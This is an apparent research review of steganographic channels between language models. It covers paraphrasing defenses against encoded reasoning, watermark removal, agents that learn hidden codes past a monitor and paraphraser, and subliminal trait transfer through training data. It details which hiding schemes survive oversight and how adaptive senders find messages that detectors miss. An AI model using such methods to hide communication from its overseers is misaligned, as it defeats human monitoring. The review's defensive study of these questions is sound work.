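| Kind of signal | Hidden string | Model writing the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Slight bias in word choice throughout (two schemes) | a few bits | Llama 2 |
| Choice among 16 opening sentences | 4 bits | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 |
| An irrelevant number at the start | 6 bits | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 |
| Invented names and acronyms | 30 bits | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 |
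| A method the model devised itself | 30 bits | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 |

GPT-3.5 did all the paraphrasing. In the tests on GPT-4, it represented a weaker model that the overseer can trust. The watermark schemes needed access to the model's word probabilities, so they ran on a small Llama 2 model, which was probably weaker than the paraphraser.

The researchers told a plain paraphraser to change the format and phrasing but keep all the information. They also showed a context-aware paraphraser the question and told it to keep only information relevant to answering it. Suppose an answer about the benefits of exercise opens with a remark about the writer's age. The plain paraphraser keeps the age, along with anything it encodes, while the context-aware one can drop it. In terms of the entropy split, the context-aware paraphraser removes the wording and also the part of the meaning that isn't needed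 to answer the question.

### Under two bits per answer

Some schemes carried several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality before paraphrasing, but almost all carried fewer than 2 bits afterwards. The shortest answers averaged about 750 characters, so 2 bits per answer is a little under 3 bits per kilobyte, the figure Roger and Greenblatt give as their main result. This figure applies to the context-aware paraphraser combined with a penalty for odd-looking answers.

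Only the invented names and the methods that models devised themselves got more than 1 bit per answer through. These two schemes also lowered the quality of the answers most.

An average of 2 bits per answer can conceal large differences between answers. Under the formula Roger and Greenblatt used, a 30-bit string that arrives intact in 8 percent of answers, and not at all in the rest, counts as 2 bits per answer. An overseer worried that a short instruction will get through even once should therefore care more about the 8 percent success rate than about the average.

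Invented names often survive paraphrasing because nothing in the text requires changing them. A town in a short story can have any name, and in one published example GPT-3.5 copied a six-letter nonsense name into its paraphrase. Roger and Greenblatt explain the difficulty with a simple model in which the decoder and the paraphraser each detect an *n*-bit payload independently with probability *q*. The payload gets through when the decoder detects it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the channel carries roughly *nq*(1 − *q*) bits per answer. For a 30-bit payload, that is 7.5 bits if each detects it half the time and 2.7 bits if each detects it 90% of the time.

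The penalty for odd-looking answers reduces this weakness but does not eliminate it. GPT-3.5 rated how suspicious each answer looked on a scale from 0 to 1, and answers above 0.5 counted against the sender. This ruled out blatant uses of invented names, but a version of the scheme limited to answers GPT-3.5 would accept still got an average of 2 bits past the paraphraser, with only a small loss of quality.

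Whether 3 bits per kilobyte is low enough depends on the use. Roger and Greenblatt think a rate that low would make encoded reasoning mostly useless. The election year in their demonstration was one of 18, which takes 4.2 bits to encode. At 3 bits per kilobyte, a model would need about 1.4 kilobytes of text to preserve that one intermediate result through paraphrasing.

Agents that work for a long time write much more than that. A 200-kilobyte transcript, about 33,000 words, could still hold 600 bits, enough for four 128-bit encryption keys or 75 characters of ordinary text at 8 bits each. The overseer can reduce the total by limiting what a receiver sees. An agent that can access only 20 kilobytes of the transcript gets at most about 60 bits, less than half a key. That is still more than enough for the one-bit answers that worry Schroeder de Witt.

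### Price, delay and lost quality

At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 rewrite GPT-4's output added only about 5 percent to the bill, because the smaller model was so much cheaper. The added delay was more serious, at about 50 percent, because GPT-3.5 was only about twice as fast as GPT-4. Both figures describe one pair of models at one time, but in general a weaker model can be far cheaper than a strong one without being far faster.

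How much paraphrasing lowered quality depended on the task. On AlpacaEval, it lowered the scores of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers by 8 percent, and honest answers also scored lower. On AQUA-RAT, the loss was very small compared with the performance gap between the two models. A math solution consists mostly of a few insights that a weaker model can restate, whereas the quality of a general answer depends partly on its wording. Roger and Greenblatt expect little loss in programming, planning, medicine or law, but a real loss in poetry or in editing a text for clarity.

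These scores measure how good an answer looks, not whether the paraphraser kept its content. In one published example, about the probability of drawing a king and then a heart, the original answer multiplies 1/52 by 1/4 and gets 1/20. The paraphrase silently corrects the product to 1/208, although neither figure is the correct solution to the card problem. Such a correction may be welcome in a homework answer, but an agent that has to act on a colleague's figure needs the one the colleague reported.

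### Limits of a test with fixed schemes

The reliability of the upper bound depends on the schemes used to estimate it. Roger and Greenblatt point out that human-written programs can run long calculations, rely on a secret agreed in advance and draw on hundreds of hours of experiments, advantages that a model may lack. In these respects the test may overstate the danger. But a model might, after long reinforcement learning, exploit regularities of language that no person would think of, and the researchers describe their own schemes as quite simple. The result therefore bounds what two people could build with the models of 2023, and later models may do better.

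The paraphraser was equally basic, just GPT-3.5 with a short instruction. Roger and Greenblatt assume that a developer would train the paraphraser after the sender, but they did not train theirs. A trained paraphraser might remove more of the hidden information. Their assumption also let them leave out some attacks, such as text that gets the paraphraser to ignore its instructions, and an untrained paraphraser may be vulnerable to these.

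A weak paraphraser that can't replace a large prime number may also be unable to replace a strong model's example of an abstract concept. It can reword the example but may not think of another that works as well. Roger and Greenblatt suggest that an evaluator could penalize unusual choices. For instance, it might expect the first example on the relevant Wikipedia page, or require code to follow a standard that leaves few choices open. These rules reduce the sender's options before the paraphraser sees the message, but they restrict honest writers just as much.

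This problem grows with the capability gap between the two models. The paraphraser has to be too weak to take part in the hidden exchange, so if senders improve and the best trustworthy paraphraser does not, rewriting will lower the quality of the output more and more. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that they can't predict this effect from their tests, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were only a generation apart. They also didn't test code or scientific papers, which they expect to be harder to paraphrase.

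### Paraphrasing against watermarks

Watermark research covers many more schemes, models and rewriters, but it is indirect evidence, for reasons that Roger and Greenblatt list. A watermark has to work on any text, and detecting it has to take little compute and raise very few false alarms, whereas a sender with a message can wait for a suitable occasion. Still, designers want a watermark to survive rewriting, just as a sender wants a message to arrive.

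In a common watermark design, a secret key splits the vocabulary differently at each step, and the model slightly favors words on a "green" list. Readers don't notice, but a detector with the key finds more green words than chance would produce. Krishna, Song and colleagues tested this design in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), using DIPPER, a paraphraser with 11 billion parameters. They trained it on different English translations of the same foreign novels, which supplied whole paragraphs with the same meaning but different wording. Users can set how many words DIPPER changes and how much it reorders the content.

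The researchers set the detector to flag 1 percent of human texts by mistake and gave DIPPER one attempt at each passage of 300 tokens:

| Strength of rewriting | Marks detected, GPT-2 XL | Marks detected, OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.9% |
| About 20% of words changed | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| About 40% | 85.8% | 84.8% |
| About 60% | 68.9% | 63.7% |
| About 60%, with reordering | 57.2% | 52.8% |

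Even at DIPPER's strongest setting, at least 94 percent of its paraphrases were as close in meaning to the original as an average pair of human translations are to each other. More than half of the watermarks were still detectable after paraphrasing, and watermarking held up better than any other detection method tested. The detection rate of DetectGPT, which looks for statistical traces of machine writing without a planted mark, fell from 70 percent to 5 percent.

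Another experiment by Krishna and colleagues helps explain why so much survived. They stored 15 million generated texts and used a standard word-matching search to look up the paraphrases. The search traced 97 percent of paraphrased book passages and 80 percent of paraphrased Wikipedia passages to their originals, so DIPPER's output evidently still shared much of its vocabulary with them.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, argued that such leftovers make paraphrasing a delay and not a cure. Suppose green words make up a share *γ* of the vocabulary, and after rewriting they are still a fraction *ε* more common than chance. A detector that demands a result *z* standard deviations above chance then needs about

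*T* = *z*²(1 − *γ*) / (*γε*²)

tokens of text. With *γ* = ¼ and *z* = 4, an excess of 50 percent takes 192 tokens to detect, one of 25 percent takes 768, and one of 10 percent takes 4,800. Halving the excess quadruples the length, much as halving the distance from a 50 percent flip rate cuts a noisy channel's capacity to a quarter.

Their measurements fit this account. After GPT-3.5 or DIPPER rewrote a marked text, the detector had a better than 85 percent chance of scoring it above an unmarked one at about 200 tokens, and better than 90 percent by 600. Guessing would give 50 percent. Human volunteers were better than the models at removing the mark, but the detector still usually found it after about 800 tokens, at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000.

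Tests from 2026 are much less favorable to the watermark. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, compared removal methods on six watermarks and three open models. On their main set of texts, a single rewrite by a language model removed 67 to 100 percent of the marks the detector had found beforehand, and DIPPER removed 55 to 100 percent. In 40 to 85 percent of all texts, the language model removed a detected mark and the rewritten text also passed an automatic quality check. The low end partly reflects a weak watermark, because the detector had found a mark in only 55 percent of those texts before the rewrite.

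Li and colleagues also found that rewriting a whole passage removed slightly fewer watermarks than editing individual words, but the resulting text passed a quality check far more often. With an open version of SynthID, Google's watermark, word-level editing removed 186 of 191 marks, but only 49 of those texts passed. Rewriting removed 178 of 192 marks, and 170 of the results passed. An overseer who has to preserve honest content would do better with rewriting.

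*VOW* (2026) found light editing much less effective than full paraphrasing at making watermarks undetectable. After 30 percent of the eligible words were replaced with synonyms, four of six watermarks were still detectable in more than 85 percent of sufficiently long texts. After full paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 or the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, no watermark was reliably detectable, and the detection rate for the paper's own watermark fell below 10 percent. The theory predicts this difference between randomly changing a limited share of the text and letting a rewriter replace most of it.

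These results are hard to reconcile with those of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who also used GPT-3.5. Part of the difference is in how detection was measured, because a detector that usually ranks marked texts above unmarked ones can still miss most marked texts when false alarms must be rare. But *VOW* also reports weaker ranking for the same family of watermarks, with different models and settings. The signal left after paraphrasing adds up with length, but a good paraphrase can leave so little that a text of ordinary length never reaches the detection threshold.

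The paraphraser doesn't need to be large. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a paraphraser with 7 billion parameters cut detection of a new watermark to 35 percent on one model's text and 57 percent on another's. On a similarity scale from 0 (unrelated texts) to 1 (identical texts), its rewrites scored 0.63 against the originals, while two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13. These results are encouraging for a defense that depends on a small, trusted paraphraser.

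### From a mark to a message

All these detectors check whether a mark is present, but hidden coordination usually requires the receiver to recover particular bits, which paraphrasing damages sooner. *MirrorMark* (2026) describes a watermark that carries 36 bits in 400 tokens. Its most accurate version recovered 98.9 percent of the bits from unedited text and 54 percent after paraphrasing, when guessing would give 50. If the errors are spread evenly, the information per text fell from about 33 bits to 0.2. The detector still recognized 58 percent of the paraphrased texts as marked, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, because it can pool evidence from the whole text, while each bit of a message depends on only a small part of it.

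The best of the competing methods recovered 62 percent of the bits after paraphrasing, or about 1.6 bits per text by the same calculation. Four hundred tokens of English are a little under 2 kilobytes, so the surviving rate is about 1 bit per kilobyte. Roger and Greenblatt found a similarly low rate using other models and mostly other kinds of signal, and this agreement makes their result more credible for messages hidden in wording.

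Error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a receiver can repair damage, help greatly against light edits. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recovered a 32-bit message exactly from 90 percent of unedited 200-token texts, compared with 21 percent for an earlier method. When synonyms replaced 10 percent of the words, it recovered 86 percent of 16-bit messages, compared with 31 percent for the earlier method. Full rewriting is a harder test. *CORE-BREW* (2026), which also uses error correction, improves on its predecessor under paraphrasing but concludes that paraphrasing, particularly by DIPPER, "remains challenging for payload recovery".

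### From wording to meaning

Watermark designers have responded by putting the signal in the text's meaning, which a faithful paraphraser preserves. Sentence-level watermarks favor certain meanings over others, so replacing words does little to them. However, many tie each sentence's mark to the sentence before it, and *AliMark* (2026) shows that paraphrasers often merge or split sentences, which breaks these links. *SAMark* (2026) avoids the problem by making each mark depend only on the meaning of its own sentence, and reports that the watermark withstands rewording combined with reordering. *DenMark* (2026) is also based on meaning, and its detectability declines more slowly than that of the alternatives as DIPPER's rewriting gets stronger.

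The designers ran these comparisons themselves and tested for the presence of a mark, not the recovery of a long message. Still, the results show that the low rates measured for word-based schemes don't carry over to signals in the content, and work on hidden messages suggests the same. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that signals carried by the content of reasoning steps survive ordinary paraphrasing, although message recovery fell by 58 to 72 percentage points when the paraphraser was told which feature to remove. Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Hand and Brain*, instead added a second model that had not seen the payload. This cut one measured channel in a synthetic math task from 2.13 to 0.08 bits per decision, at a task accuracy of 0.96.

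## Experiments in which agents adapt to paraphrasing

Unlike the sender in a test with a fixed encoding scheme, agents that work together repeatedly find out, at least indirectly, whether their signals arrive, because their shared task succeeds or fails. Dineen and colleagues tested whether that feedback is enough for two agents to build a hidden channel, and whether they can still build one when a paraphraser rewrites every message. In their simplest game, the sender picked one of four ready-made summaries, but for the paraphrasing tests they used a harder game in which the sender wrote its own.

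### A confidential finding and a public report

The sender works for a security company and the receiver for one of its customers. Both have the same short public report about an incident. One of four network connections is malicious, chosen at random each round, and only the sender knows which. The sender writes a one-sentence summary of the report, and the receiver then blocks one connection. The team scores if the receiver blocks the malicious one, but the sender's instructions forbid it to disclose which one that is. A monitor reads the report and each summary, and stops any message that appears to reveal or encode something.

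Nobody gave the agents a code, and their weights stayed fixed, but each agent kept a history of earlier rounds. The receiver learned only whether it was right, while the sender also saw which connection the receiver had blocked. After 60 rounds, the researchers froze the histories and ran 16 checks per game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was always the receiver and the monitor. Five models each acted as sender in ten games: three versions of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

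| Sender | Correct | Correct with a standard reply | Correct with receiver's history erased | Messages delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 27.5% | 26.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 20.6% | 26.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 21.2% | 20.6% | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 22.5% | 30.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 25.6% | 30.6% | 10.0% |

In the standard-reply control, the researchers replaced every message with the same sentence. Sol's accuracy fell close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the information was in the messages. It also fell close to chance when they kept the messages but erased the receiver's history, so only a receiver with experience of the earlier rounds could read them. When they substituted an update written for a different finding, the receiver chose that other finding in all 160 decisions.

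The wording contained little for the monitor to flag. Dineen and colleagues later judged that 228 of the 320 final updates from Sol and Terra added nothing to the report and contained no spelled-out name. The receiver identified the finding from 220 of these 228 updates when it had its history, and from 63 when it did not.

The other models did much worse. Luna's messages usually arrived but gave the receiver no information. Opus formed a channel in three games out of ten. Sonnet scored below chance because nearly all of its final messages were rejected, and rejected messages count as errors. In an earlier study that the incident game built on, even among Sol pairs, only two of 20 met the researchers' criterion for a working channel.

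Agents can learn a code from one right-or-wrong result per round because every result eliminates possibilities. Suppose the sender uses four fixed sentences and the receiver keeps a list of possible meanings for each, crossing out every wrong guess. Dineen and colleagues calculate that this receiver would average 71 percent after eight rounds and 99 percent after 24. A receiver that also knows that no two sentences share a meaning would reach 97 percent after eight. Neither method works if the sender draws evenly from a trillion possible texts, because the receiver would almost never see the same one twice. The Sol pairs must therefore have relied on wordings, or features of wording, that recurred. A paraphraser that rewrites at random can disrupt the code by making those wordings or features recur less often.

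### Paraphrasing before and after the agents learn

In the first paraphrasing test, a separate Sol agent rewrote the final updates from the ten finished Sol games. It saw only the report and the message. Correct answers fell from 158 out of 160 (98.8 percent) to 72 (45 percent).

In the second test, the same kind of paraphraser rewrote every accepted message in three new games, starting with the first exchange. Neither agent was told about the paraphrasing. The sender's history contained its original wording, while the receiver saw only the rewrites. After 20 rounds, all three pairs trailed matched pairs whose messages arrived unchanged. After 60 rounds, they answered 12, 14 and 14 of the 16 checks correctly, while the matched pairs answered all 16. With a standard reply, the paraphrased pairs answered only four or five checks correctly, and with the receiver's history erased, they answered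 between zero and six.

With the conversion from accuracy to capacity used earlier, which assumes that errors fall evenly on the wrong answers, the results are:

| Paraphrasing | Correct | Bits per message | Messages for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 1.89 | about 68 |
| Added after 60 rounds | 45% | 0.14 | about 945 |
| From the first round, weakest game | 75% | 0.79 | about 162 |
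| From the first round, other two games | 87.5% | 1.26 | about 102 |

Paraphrasing from the start removed only 33 to 58 percent of the estimated information, compared with 93 percent when it was added late. The updates were about 110 characters long, so the pairs that learned through the paraphraser sent very roughly 7 to 12 bits per kilobyte. Roger and Greenblatt's fixed schemes transmitted about 3 bits per kilobyte, although their paraphraser also had information about which content was relevant, and they penalized odd-looking answers.

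A simplified example shows why the timing matters. Suppose the sender uses wordings A, B, C and D for the four findings, and the paraphraser always turns A into W, B into X, and both C and D into Y. A receiver that learned the code from A to D has never seen W, X or Y and may have to guess. A receiver that saw the rewrites from the start can learn what they mean. It always gets the first two findings right and gets the other two right half the time, for an accuracy of 75 percent. The sender can see which rounds fail, so it can try other wordings in place of D until one produces a rewrite the receiver can tell apart from W, X and Y.

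The 45 percent from the late test therefore measures how badly an old code fits the rewritten messages. An ideal receiver might extract more information from the same rewrites. Because the researchers froze the histories before testing, the result doesn't show how quickly an established pair would recover if the paraphrasing continued. The sender can adapt just by keeping the wordings that work, without knowing that a paraphraser exists.

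Three games show that agents can learn to communicate through a paraphraser, but they are too few to show how often agents would. Even within one game, 12 correct answers out of 16 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 48 to 93 percent, or 0.2 to 1.5 bits per message. The conditions also favored learning because the report never changed, the same four findings kept recurring, and feedback arrived immediately. A pair would get no such practice with a secret that comes up only once. But real agents may exchange far more than 60 messages.

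The choice of paraphraser is another limitation. Sol paraphrased messages between copies of itself, so it may have shared the agents' preferences, making its rewrites easier for them to predict. Roger and Greenblatt recommended a weaker model, which might be harder for the agents to predict but might equally repeat itself more. Only testing other paraphrasers could settle this.

The result still needs replication. In *Scales of AI Covert Communication*, Ding, Engels and Yang found that Gemini 2 and Llama 3 could settle on a shared encryption strategy and succeed more than 90 percent of the time after 20 rounds. This gives some independent support to the claim that models can learn a code from experience, but not to the claim that they can learn it through a paraphraser.

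### How often the rewrites kept the facts

The paraphraser often changed the content, even though it had a short public report to work from and instructions to add nothing. In the late test, Dineen and colleagues judged that only 28 of 160 rewrites preserved the facts of an original that was itself faithful to the report. The other 132 include cases in which the sender had already gone beyond the report, so the paraphraser wasn't responsible for every failure. But in 45 rewrites it described logs that were available or awaiting review as under active review, which could matter to a customer deciding whether to start its own review.

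These changes don't explain why late paraphrasing worked. For the 28 faithful rewrites, correct answers fell from 28 to 12, so 43 percent were still correct, close to the overall figure.

Unfaithful rewrites make the games with paraphrasing from the start harder to interpret. Only ten of the 48 final checks in those games had rewrites that were faithful by the same standard. The receiver got nine of the ten right, but it also got six right with the standard reply, so these checks are weak evidence that the code survived in wording alone. The paraphraser may have accidentally helped the agents. If it reliably turned one of the sender's phrasings into a false claim about the logs, it made the messages differ in meaning as well as wording, which is easier for the receiver to detect.

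### A sender that switches between signals

Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested a more limited kind of adaptation in *StegoGuard-LM*. Their sender uses two preset kinds of signal rather than inventing a code. One is based on the probability ranks of words and the other on synonyms, and the sender switches to the other when a message fails to arrive intact. A small model, Gemma 2 2B, rewrites only the responses that a detector flags.

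The researchers ran 48 responses through four rounds. A sender that repeated its first attempt got six messages through in the last round. A sender that switched got 12 through when the rewriting was deterministic, meaning the same text always produced the same rewrite, and 13 when it was randomized. The gains weren't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. All the successful messages used synonyms, which the detector often missed.

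That gap in detection mattered more than the quality of the rewriting. In a larger test with 104 synonym messages, rewriting everything stopped 103. Rewriting only what a sensitive detector flagged stopped 72 and altered 35 of 104 innocent responses. When the detector was set to keep false alarms near 1 percent, selective rewriting left all but one of the hidden messages intact. If an overseer rewrites selectively to save money or preserve quality, an adaptive sender can therefore search for messages that the detector misses.

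Random rewriting had no clear advantage in this experiment. With three random rewrites per message, seven of the 104 synonym messages survived at least once, compared with one under deterministic rewriting. A sender that can repeat a message gets another chance with every random rewrite. Repetition doesn't help against deterministic rewriting, which always changes the same text in the same way, but this regularity makes the rewriting easier to learn, as in the example with W, X and Y. The sender here could only switch between known signals, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a sender could gain by learning the rewriting.

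In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a harder test in which a sender keeps revising its code to evade a detector while the agents use tools and keep memories. The published results are placeholders, so the paper doesn't yet provide evidence either way.

### Clearing histories

The code in the incident game depended on the receiver's memory, so erasing that memory is an obvious complement to paraphrasing. Dineen and colleagues measured the effect of erasing memory throughout play in 20 games with the four ready-made summaries. Sol pairs that kept both histories reached 94.7 percent. Clearing the receiver's history after every round reduced this to 24.7 percent, while clearing only the sender's reduced it to 38.8 percent, so the receiver's memory is more important to clear.

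Shortening the history had almost no effect once the agents had learned a code. In the incident game, a receiver limited to the last eight rounds still answered about 96 percent of the final checks correctly, because eight rounds contained enough examples to reconstruct the code. The researchers didn't test whether a pair limited to eight rounds from the start could form a code.

Work on open coordination suggests that agents might adapt to paraphrasing. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, gave agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash a choice of ten letters and rewarded them for matching a partner. The agents formed conventions even though they remembered only their last two, five or ten interactions. In decentralized networks, agents with longer memory took longer to settle on a convention. But these agents saw their partner's choice after every round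 and had no secret to convey, so their task was easier than hidden coordination.

An overseer also has to clear any notes the agents keep. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents to develop a code openly, and revealed the right answer after each round. All the agents could see their last 20 rounds, and some also kept a private notebook. Those with a notebook reached about 87 percent accuracy with 25 possible signals, and they coped better than the others as the number of signals grew. However, agents whose notes were limited to a fixed list of entries did worse than agents with no notes. The experiment did not test clearing the chat while keeping the notebook, but a notebook that records a code would presumably preserve it.

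Erasing all of the agents' histories still leaves the expectations built into their weights. In a version where signaling was allowed, Sol pairs chose among 64 sentences about weather, time of day and place. They matched values to sentences correctly 87.5 percent of the time before they had interacted. That is about 4.7 bits per message, more than twice what the pairs in the incident game achieved after 60 rounds. Erasing histories works against codes that depend on experience, but it works much less well when the available messages have an obvious order.

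### Withholding feedback

Without feedback, the agents can't learn which wordings work. When Sonnet sent ready-made summaries to Sol, Sol reached 64.7 percent accuracy with truthful scores and 25 percent with none. Dineen and colleagues also replaced each score with one drawn at random from the game's earlier results. Accuracy was 24 percent in those games, compared with 53.3 percent in a matched set with real scores. Randomly perturbing the feedback can therefore stop a code from forming even if the messages arrive unchanged.

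Overseers have to start withholding feedback early to prevent a code from forming. In another experiment, Sol pairs reached 53.8 percent after eight rounds with feedback. Pairs that continued to receive feedback reached 87.5 percent by round 24, while those that stopped receiving it stayed at about 58 percent. Withholding feedback therefore stopped further learning but left the existing code in place. An overseer who suspects that a code has already formed would also need to clear the agents' histories.

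Agents also need feedback for legitimate work. A team that never learns whether it blocked the right connection can't get better at it, and it would learn the wrong lessons from false scores. In many tasks the overseer couldn't hide the outcome anyway, because the agents can see whether the program runs or the customer pays.

### Changing partners and paraphrasers

Changing partners would separate a sender from the receiver that has learned its code. Dineen and colleagues didn't rotate agents during play, but they gave receivers the history of a different game, which is a reasonable stand-in for a new partner. The codes were mostly specific to a pair, since accuracy fell to 33.2 percent for Sonnet sending to Sol and to 19.6 percent in a set of Sol games that allowed signaling.

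A convention can spread when agents regularly rotate partners within a fixed group. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment, each of 16 agents had three possible partners, and a random draw decided which pair played next. Conventions still formed, although networks with tightly connected clusters kept more competing ones. A new partner may also find it easier to coordinate if it is the same model. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, told agents to develop covert languages and found that pairs with similar architectures did better than mixed pairs when they hadn't shared the language. These results favor replacing a partner with a different model and clearing its history, but a direct test is needed to measure how much that helps.

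Changing the paraphraser is also still a proposal. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a model with one paraphraser and deploying it with a very different one, in the hope that any code it learned would fail to transfer. It cites earlier work in which two models trained against a paraphraser still coordinated. The paraphraser could also be changed during use. A sudden change should leave the receiver with a code that no longer fits the messages, much as in the late test. Frequent changes might prevent a code from settling, but they might also push the agents toward signals that every faithful paraphraser preserves, such as the choice of facts.

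### Messages with no room for a choice of wording

The standard-reply control in the incident game was, in effect, a stronger defense than paraphrasing. The report was public and never changed, so an overseer could have sent every customer the same summary. Doing so reduced Sol's accuracy to 27.5 percent, and the customer would have lost nothing.

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to messages that have to carry information for a task. The sender, a small Qwen model, reads an incident record and tells a receiver which of 16 routes to use. It is also given a private bit unrelated to the route. By choosing among its own ordinary drafts, the sender conveyed that bit in all 8,192 test rounds. Its routing accuracy was 98.6 percent, compared with 98.9 percent for an honest sender.

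The defense reduces each message to a standard form that contains only the route. The receiver makes the same decisions as before, but the sender can now signal only by naming a different route, which will usually be wrong. If the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for every route, the leak in bits is at most twice the rate of routing errors, or 0.028 bits per message in this test. This limit applies even if the sender and receiver share a secret key, and practice can't raise it while the error rate stays the same. A sender willing to misroute more incidents could leak more, but an overseer who checks the routes can count those errors. The method suits tasks whose legitimate content fits a short list of values, but not tasks in which an agent has to explain a new finding in prose.

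## Experiments on hidden signals in training data

Clearing an agent's history can erase a code it learned in conversation, but not what it learned in training. Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In subliminal learning, the student acquires a trait of the teacher from data that seem unrelated to that trait.

Alex Cloud and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in *Nature* in 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), they prompted a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to favor a particular animal or tree, had it generate only numbers, and trained a student model on them. The student named the teacher's favorite more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent when the teacher had no favorite. Training on the teacher's code also transmitted the preference.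 Numbers from a misaligned teacher led students to give harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666.

A teacher model can pass a trait to its student without anyone intending it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) notes that teachers transmit preferences they acquired through training. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the system prompt used in many of these experiments, which tells the teacher to fill its answers with love for a particular animal and might lead it to plant hints. Cloud told Scientific American (*Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*) that even the model that generated the numbers can't pick out those associated with a trait better than chance. A similar effect occurs in small handwritten-digit classifiers, which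 have no intentions.

Training data can therefore be a covert channel even when the sender isn't trying to communicate. Penalties can't deter an unintentional sender, so the overseer has to change the data or the training instead. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said in the Live Science article *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* that he thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

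### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is the size of the step. The inner product of that change with Δ shows whether the student is moving toward the teacher:

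Δ · (*ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η*‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student moves toward the teacher unless Δ has no effect on the outputs. The formula has no term for what the data is about.

For example, suppose learning to love owls raised one weight, *a*, by 2 and another, *b*, by 1, and the model's numerical output is *a* + *b*. The teacher's output is then higher by 3. Training a student with the same starting weights to match it will raise both *a* and *b*, including whichever one affects the preference for owls. In a different model, the numerical output might be *b* − *a*. Training that model to raise its output would lower *a*, which could weaken the preference.

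The theorem covers only one small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result that is of little use once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that it doesn't guarantee that later steps will keep moving in the same direction. Language models are trained over many steps, usually on sampled text alone, so the theorem makes the effect plausible but doesn't predict its size.

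Blank and colleagues found a mechanism that fits language models better. Prompting the teacher to love cats shifts its internal activity in a consistent direction, and the student learns a similar shift. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers, almost none of the preference transferred. The shift also affects which numbers the teacher writes, but this effect is largely specific to that model, which would explain why a different model learns little from the numbers.

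"Different" here mainly means different starting weights. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) note that traits passed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which share a starting point but had different later training. Adding noise to the weights is no defense if both models still share a starting point. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, and transfer increased by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama.

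Subliminal learning can transfer skills as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model trained to count letters answered unrelated general requests. After a student model was trained on those answers, its score on counting letters rose from 27.3 to 44.1 percent.

### How fragile the effect is

In 2025 Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that small changes could weaken the transfer. According to a summary of the work in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), less of the trait transferred when the student's task prompts were paraphrases of the ones the teacher had answered. Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different biases would write a different next word or number.

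In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the trait also depends on the context in which the student is tested. They trained one student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student named the wolf in 98 percent of answers under the same prompt, 13 percent with no system prompt and 1 percent under a prompt that called it Qwen. An evaluator who tests a student only in a context unlike the one used in training may therefore miss a trait that reappears in the training context.

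Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning was an artifact of low-rank adaptation, a common method that restricts training to a small add-on to the model's weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) partly overturned this. With about 26,000 number sequences, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student that could change all its weights. But students that could change all their weights also acquired the preference when they were trained on far more new examples. Repeating a small set didn't have the same effect.

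A weak signal can become effective in a large dataset, so light noise may not be enough to block it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that some of the signal consists of very simple statistics. The experimenters counted how often a biased teacher began a sequence with each number, then built synthetic sequences from those frequencies alone. These retained 40 to 92 percent of the transfer. If an overseer replaced a tenth of such numbers with draws from a fixed distribution, every difference in frequency would shrink by only a tenth, and a larger dataset might compensate for that.

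### Rewriting prompts and answers

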